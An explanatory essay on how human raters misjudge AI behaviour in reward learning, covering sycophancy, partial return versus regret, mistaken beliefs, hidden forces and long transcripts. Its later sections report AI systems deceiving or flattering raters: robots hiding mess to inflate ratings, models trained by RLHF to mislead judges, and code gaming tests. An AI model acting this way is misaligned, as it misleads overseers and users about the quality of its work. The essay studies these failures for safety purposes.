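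The written rule didn't prevent the release, because none of OpenAI's pre-deployment checks tested for sycophancy. The results of those checks looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. The only warning came from expert testers who had spent time talking to the model, some of whom felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They were judging examples too, but they knew the Model Spec well and weren't asking for help with their own lives. OpenAI released the update despite their doubts and later called that the wrong decision. It has since begun adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

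## Errors people make when judging behaviour they are shown

People can misjudge behaviour even when they have seen it. The users who rated GPT-4o's flattering answers, for example, had read them. People who are shown behaviour don't have to imagine it, but they still have to decide what counts, guess what would have happened next and notice the details that matter. They make mistakes in all three, and a system that learns from their judgments can learn the wrong thing even from a sensible one.

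### Three readings of one choice

Suppose a car has to reach a town. It loses 1 point for each minute on the road and 100 points for going over a cliff. At a fork, it can follow a road along the cliff edge, which takes 5 minutes, or an inland road, which takes 10. A person watches two clips, one of each road, showing the first 3 minutes after the fork. Nothing goes wrong in either clip.

The person might count only what happened in the clips. Both cars drove for 3 minutes, so both score −3. The person might instead judge the decisions. A perfect driver would take the cliff road, so the car on that road made no mistake, while the other chose a road that takes 5 minutes longer. Or the person might add what they expect to happen next. If they think the car on the cliff road has a 10% chance of going over the edge just before the town, they would expect it to lose 2 more points for time and 10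 for the risk. The car on the inland road would lose 7 more.

| What the person judges | Usual name | Cliff clip | Inland clip | Chance of picking the cliff clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward so far | Partial return | −3 | −3 | 50% |
| Quality of the decisions | Regret (lower is better) | 0 | 5 | 99% |
| Reward so far plus expected future | Bootstrapped return | −15 | −10 | 1% |

The last column comes from putting the difference between the scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. The scores themselves are

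partial return = Σ r(s_t, a_t)

regret = Σ [V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)]

bootstrapped return = Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)

The sums run over the steps in the clip, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. V\*(s) is the highest total reward available from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) is the highest total available from s if the agent takes action a first, so the difference between them is the reward lost by taking a. V(s_T) is the person's estimate of the reward still to come after the clip's last state, which can be wrong.

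A learning system has to assume one of these readings. Christiano and colleagues assumed partial return, as did most later systems. A system that assumes partial return can explain a choice only by something in the clips. If this person picks the inland clip, the system infers that they like inland roads, and it would then send even a flawless driver the long way round.

### What people seem to judge

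In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the first two readings on people. In their game, a delivery van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and lost points for each move. They taught participants these values as dollar amounts and let them drive the van. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, they had 1,812 preferences between pairs of clips, given by 50 people.

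Regret predicted these preferences better than partial return. Its average loss, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to people's actual answers, was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin flip. This means regret typically assigned the person's answer a probability of about 57%, and partial return about 54%, so even regret predicted single answers only weakly. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people also tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more.

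This is good evidence that people look beyond the reward in the clip, but weaker evidence that they judge decisions rather than prospects. Every move in the game had a predictable result, so regret and a bootstrapped return based on correct expectations both favour a clip that ends in a promising position.

A wrong assumption about how people judge behaviour matters most when there are few preferences to learn from. With small sets, a system that assumed regret learned near-optimal delivery more often than one that made the other assumption, but both assumptions led to near-optimal behaviour with the largest sets.

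But more answers can't fix every problem. Suppose the system adds 2 points to every minute of the two drives, so that a minute earns 1 point instead of costing 1. Both three-minute clips gain 6 points, so partial return predicts the same choice as before, but the car now scores highest by never arriving. Knox and colleagues prove that partial return can't distinguish these two reward functions, while regret can, because the change alters which decisions are good. In their experiments on tasks that end when the agent succeeds, partial return failed badly until they added a workaround.

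Judging by results also rewards luck. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of winning W or losing 10, and declining it is worth 0. A person who judges only by outcomes, and makes no mistakes in comparing them, will prefer a clip of the win to a clip of declining, and a clip of declining to a clip of the loss. These preferences are the same whether W is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if W is more than 10. The person has seen every possible outcome here, so this error is separate from the problem of rare failures missing from a sample.

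One remedy is to tell people what to judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes several attempts in the delivery game. Showing groups of about 40 people each clip's partial return or regret brought their preferences closer to the corresponding model. This shows that people can adapt, but a designer can't calculate either number without the reward function the system is supposed to learn.

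Training people to work out the numbers themselves is more practical, and in groups of ten it also changed their answers. Answers from the group trained on regret led to better learned rewards. The group trained on partial return followed that model more closely than an untrained group did, but a system that learned from the trained group's answers performed worse, apparently because of the problem with points per minute. When people learned about regret in one game and then judged clips from another, their answers came no closer to regret, and the researchers suspect fatigue was the cause.

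In the small experiment mentioned earlier, changing only the question had weaker effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers a little towards partial return, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant shift towards regret. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect.

### Mistaken beliefs about the environment

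To judge the quality of a decision, a person has to know what it would lead to. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested how people's feedback changes when their beliefs about a decision's consequences change. The 211 participants, nearly all from Arizona State University, helped a character called Elfie plan routes to a cookie across maps with 12 to 25 holes. Everyone had the same goal, which was to get the cookie without falling in. Elfie never walked the routes, so participants couldn't learn from watching whether she would slip.

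Shaheen and colleagues randomly gave participants maps covered in either dry grass or ice. As a baseline, participants drew some routes of their own and rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a path beside the holes. They then received one of two randomly assigned messages. One described the ground as stable and the edges as completely safe, while the other described extremely slippery tiles that sloped towards the holes. Neither message told participants which route to choose.

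Participants rated the risk again, then gave three kinds of feedback in random order, with five scored rounds of each:

- In the comparison game, they picked one of two routes, one planned for stable ground and one for slippery ground.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a planned route to change it.
- In the off-switch game, they placed up to five obstacles. Each one interrupted the plan and made Elfie plan again from there.

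The researchers scored all the feedback by whether it was closer to the best routes for slippery ground or for stable ground. To plan the slippery routes, they gave every tile beside a hole a one-in-three chance of making Elfie slip.

They also estimated how much of the message's effect came from the change in perceived risk. On grass, the safe message lowered perceived risk by 1.33 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of perceived risk shifted the feedback by 0.45. Multiplying the two gives an estimated shift in feedback of 0.59 from the change in perceived risk.

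| Effect of the safe message, in standard deviations | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| On perceived risk | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| On feedback, through perceived risk | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| On feedback, in other ways | −0.48 | −0.66 |

The sum of the last two rows shows that the safe message moved feedback by about one standard deviation towards the direct routes on both kinds of map. Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between comparisons, corrections and the off switch, so replacing one with another probably wouldn't remove the problem.

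The evidence for the total effect is strong because participants received their messages at random. The split between the rows is less certain. Shaheen and colleagues measured perceived risk with a single question and couldn't assign it at random, so something else may have influenced both the risk ratings and the feedback. Some participants may also have done what they thought the researchers wanted. The size of the effect is specific to this design, in which the researchers used stark messages and chose maps where the two beliefs called for very different routes.

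A system that ignores such beliefs will mistake them for wishes. Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps, the detour takes 14, and each step loses 1 point. Someone who wrongly believes the ground is slippery picks the detour. If the system knows the ground is firm and assumes the person knows it too, it has to conclude that this person would give up more than 6 points to avoid walking beside holes, even when it is safe. From then on, Elfie would take detours even on dry grass.

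The participants saw complete routes but still had to imagine what would happen on them, so judging examples also depends on imagination, although the person has less to imagine. A recording of Elfie walking would help only partly. With a one-in-three chance of slipping on each tile beside a hole, she would cross two such tiles safely 44% of the time, so one safe crossing is weak evidence about how slippery the ground is. Shaheen and colleagues add that a cautious person may stop an agent before it reaches the edge, and so never find out that the edge was safe.

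Some descriptions avoid the error, such as "Get the cookie without falling in", which is right whatever the ground is like. But "Stay two tiles away from every hole" reflects the mistaken belief, just as a comparison does. The trial didn't include descriptions, so we can't tell from it which kind people would have given.

The obvious remedy is to explain the dynamics before asking for feedback. The trial suggests this could work, since a few sentences of explanation changed what people believed and how they answered. Designers would need to know the dynamics themselves and notice which of them people are likely to get wrong.

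### Mistaken beliefs about the agent

The person who feared for the car on the cliff road might know the road well but doubt the driver's ability. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, which uses a similar pair of roads, that people consider an agent's ability when they compare its behaviour. In their human study, simple prompts about an agent's capabilities significantly changed people's preferences.

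It is unclear how well people should assume the agent will play when they judge its moves. Suppose a safe move is worth 0, while a risky one leads to a position where the agent can win 10 points or lose 10, depending on its next move. If the agent plays the winning move with probability q, the risky move is worth 20q − 10 on average, so it is the better choice only if q is above 0.5. A person who assumes perfect play will prefer the risky move. If the trained agent then finds the winning move only 30% of the time, it loses 4 points on average by following that preference. A person who expects too little of a capable agent will prefer the safe move, and the agent will learn to pass up 10 points.

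Dandekar and colleagues therefore suggest that people should judge with the agent's ability after training in mind, which they can hardly know during training. In simulations, assuming that the agent was perfect often led to worse results than a more realistic belief. If someone has measured what the agent can and can't do, telling raters is an easy way to make their beliefs more accurate.

### Separating goals from beliefs

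A system can try to infer people's beliefs along with their goal, instead of correcting those beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose using the bootstrapped return for this. The system uses the same choices to learn a function r for what the person wants and a function V for how well they expect things to turn out from each state.

The system can tell these apart because r counts at every step of a clip, while V counts only at the end. In the cliff example, a person who fears an accident will dislike clips that end on the cliff road but won't mind one in which the car has passed the cliff and reached the town. A person who hates cliff roads themselves will dislike both. With enough clips of both kinds, the system can attribute the fear to V without changing r.

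A system that assumes regret can't make this distinction if it treats the person's expectations as correct. Marklund and Van Roy illustrate this with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, so they prefer a clip in which it moves left. A system that assumes regret will infer that something valuable is on the left. A system that assumes the bootstrapped return learns that the person expects good things there, and still learns that the goal is the treasure.

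Marklund and Van Roy prove that any r and V that fit all the person's preferences between clips will give the right goal, under two main assumptions. A reward function must be able to express what the person wants in the long run, and the person must judge every clip as if the same imagined policy and dynamics would take over when it ends. A real person might break the second assumption by expecting a careful driver after one clip and a reckless one after another. The method also performed well in simulations with mistaken beliefs. It is unclear whether it works as well with people, who give far fewer and noisier answers.

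### What a clip leaves out

People can also misjudge behaviour because the recording doesn't show what matters. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a robot with it and revises it. To check the trained robots' benchmark scores, two of the researchers watched 257 clips and rated how fully each robot had completed its task. They didn't know which system had produced each clip.

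| Group of tasks | What the robots did | Correlation between ratings and benchmark score | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | Pressed buttons, opened drawers | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo | Ran, swam, balanced | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | Fed, washed or scratched a patient | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) | 0.24 | 0.45 |
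| HumanoidBench | Walked, crawled | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The brackets give 95% intervals, and the last two columns run from 0 to 1. Anyone can see whether a drawer is open, but success in the Assistax tasks depends on whether the tool touches the patient and how hard, which the raters often couldn't make out. They saw a robot arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, and rated it well above its score. One robot scored well on the benchmark's written reward for scratching an itch, even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

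The low correlation for HumanoidBench is different, because much of the fault lies with the benchmark's score. Speed is hard to judge from a video of a strange gait, but the raters were harsher than the benchmark mainly because the robots flailed. The benchmark's reward defines walking by posture and speed, and the researchers wrote simple programs that earned a comparable reward by hopping backwards or rocking in place. The raters noticed problems that the reward didn't capture, so the correlation of 0.26 can't be used as a measure of human error.

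The study had only two raters, both authors who knew the tasks well, so it can't show how accurately people judge robots in general. Ordinary raters might do worse. The interval for Assistax is also so wide that the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to nearly as high as for Meta-World.

Two common safeguards, agreement between raters and rater confidence, look doubtful on this evidence. Agreement was high, with a correlation of 0.83 on the 24 clips that both raters scored, but two people who can't see a force can agree and both be wrong. Ratings differed from the benchmark score by an average of 0.19 when raters felt sure, 0.32 when they had medium confidence and 0.27 when they had low confidence, and these differences could be due to chance.

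The researchers recommend giving automated judges the measurements that a video doesn't show, such as speed. Giving people these measurements also makes sense, but someone first has to think of including a measurement such as force.

Raters also need a way to report that they can't see enough to judge. The two researchers flagged 13 of their ratings as impossible to make, and Knox and colleagues gave their participants a "can't tell" button. Being unable to see enough is different from being torn between two options, which an earlier section covered. If a person who can't see how hard a robot is pressing has to choose anyway, they will pick each clip about half the time, and the system will learn that force hardly matters. Both studies dropped the unusable answers from their main analyses. That prevents this error, but a system that drops every answer about force learns nothing about it.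 It is better to treat "can't tell" as a request for another camera angle or a sensor reading.

### Agents that learn to use the blind spot

In the examples so far, information was missing because of what the camera happened to leave out. Through training, an agent can also learn to exploit what the person doesn't see. Lang and colleagues (2024) analysed this mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a person sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about which runs could have produced what they saw, and rates the run by its expected value under that belief.

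Suppose a robot tidies a room while its owner is out, and the owner sees only the finished room. A careful tidy-up is worth 4. Sweeping everything behind the sofa is worth −6, but the room looks the same. If the owner thinks 90% of tidy-looking rooms result from careful work, they value any such room at 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6, or 3. They therefore overrate the work of a robot that hid the mess by 9 points. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

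The careful robot's run is worth 4 points, but the owner rates it at 3. The robot could instead leave the sofa pulled out to show that there is nothing behind it. If the inconvenience lowers the run's value by half a point, the owner, who can now see everything, correctly rates it at 3.5. Training will favour this run over the one rated at 3, although the owner would be better off with the sofa in its place. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification.

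Collecting more ratings doesn't help with either problem, because every owner with the same view makes the same mistake. Lang and colleagues show that a system can sometimes recover the true goal if it knows exactly what the person could see. In other cases, several goals fit the feedback equally well, and the system can identify the true one only if the person gets a better view.

People can also misjudge behaviour when they have all the evidence, if checking it takes too long. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained language models on human-style feedback to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an output was correct. They approved more outputs from the models after training than before, but the outputs were no more likely to be right. The share of wrong outputs that people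 accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but the feedback favoured whatever convinced the judges, and a well-argued wrong answer is as convincing as a right one. This is a more serious objection to judging examples than random mistakes are, because training selects for agents that cause judges to make mistakes. Even someone who judges today's outputs carefully may judge poorly once a model has been trained on their approval.

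Some of these errors come from the time limit, and people with an hour and the means to run a program would catch more of them. Describing the desired behaviour can also go wrong. A programmer can replace "looks right to me" with a list of tests that the code must pass, but a model can learn to pass those tests with code that fails elsewhere. Still, another person can inspect a written test and add to it, and an elegant explanation doesn't affect its result.

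### Peaks and endings

A person who watches a whole run usually rates it from memory. In 1993, Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues asked people to hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

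Roughly, people remember an episode as the average of its most intense moment and its last, and largely ignore how long it took. Suppose a robot hits a chair, which the owner finds annoying at 8 out of 10, and the run ends there. The owner remembers the run as an 8. If the robot hits the chair and then circles the room pointlessly for five minutes, which the owner rates a 2, the owner remembers the run as a 5. The owner may therefore prefer the second run, even though it wasted more time.

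In reward learning, preferring clips that end well isn't always an error. If the robot will carry on after the clip, its final position helps predict how well it will do next, and the bootstrapped return counts it for that reason. The preference is a mistake only if the run ends with the clip, or if people give the ending more weight than the robot's likely future justifies. A system can't easily tell from people's choices alone whether they are making this mistake.

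The evidence for robots is also indirect, because the people in the cold-water experiment were remembering their own pain, not assessing a recording. Clips of one or two seconds, like those in the 2017 experiments, are too short for the effect to matter much. For longer runs, people can rate each moment as they watch, as Rahtz and colleagues' contractors did by drawing curves, so that their ratings don't depend on what they remember at the end.

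### Runs too long to watch

Language-model agents can now work on a single task for hours, and the record may be longer than anyone wants to read. At the pace assumed earlier for chatbot answers, a 100,000-word transcript takes more than seven hours to read, so comparing two takes two working days. None of the studies above asked people to make comparisons like this. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* notes that language-model training mostly uses preferences between single responses, and that comparisons of multi-turn interactions aren't yet common.

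Designers can shorten the judging task by cutting a run into pieces, but someone who sees ten minutes from the middle of an eight-hour run has to guess whether an odd-looking step will help later. The shorter the piece, the more the judgment depends on the person's beliefs about the agent and the environment.

A judge may also see only samples from the whole run. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a language model that could interpret images judged each run from 20 evenly spaced frames. An Assistax run lasts 1,000 steps, so the model saw one frame for every 50 steps. If the robot presses too hard for 10 steps, the chance that any frame shows it is about one in five, and even then the force may not be visible. On high-scoring runs, the model's ratings were off by 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters, who watched the full clips. The sparse frames probably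 contributed to the model's larger error, though it may have done worse for other reasons too.

A summary is the most convenient option, but a person who reads one is judging a description of the run instead of the behaviour itself, and whoever writes the summary decides what to leave out. If the agent writes it and training rewards runs whose summaries people like, the agent has the same incentive as the robot with the sofa. An independent summariser weakens that incentive but can still omit the one command that deleted a customer's files because the other 3,000 commands were routine.

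A program can check a written rule, such as "never delete files outside the project folder", against all 3,000 commands in a long run in seconds, which even a careful person can't do. It can then show a person only the steps that may have broken the rule, with enough context to judge them. The person still judges examples, but somebody has to describe the danger before the program can look for it.
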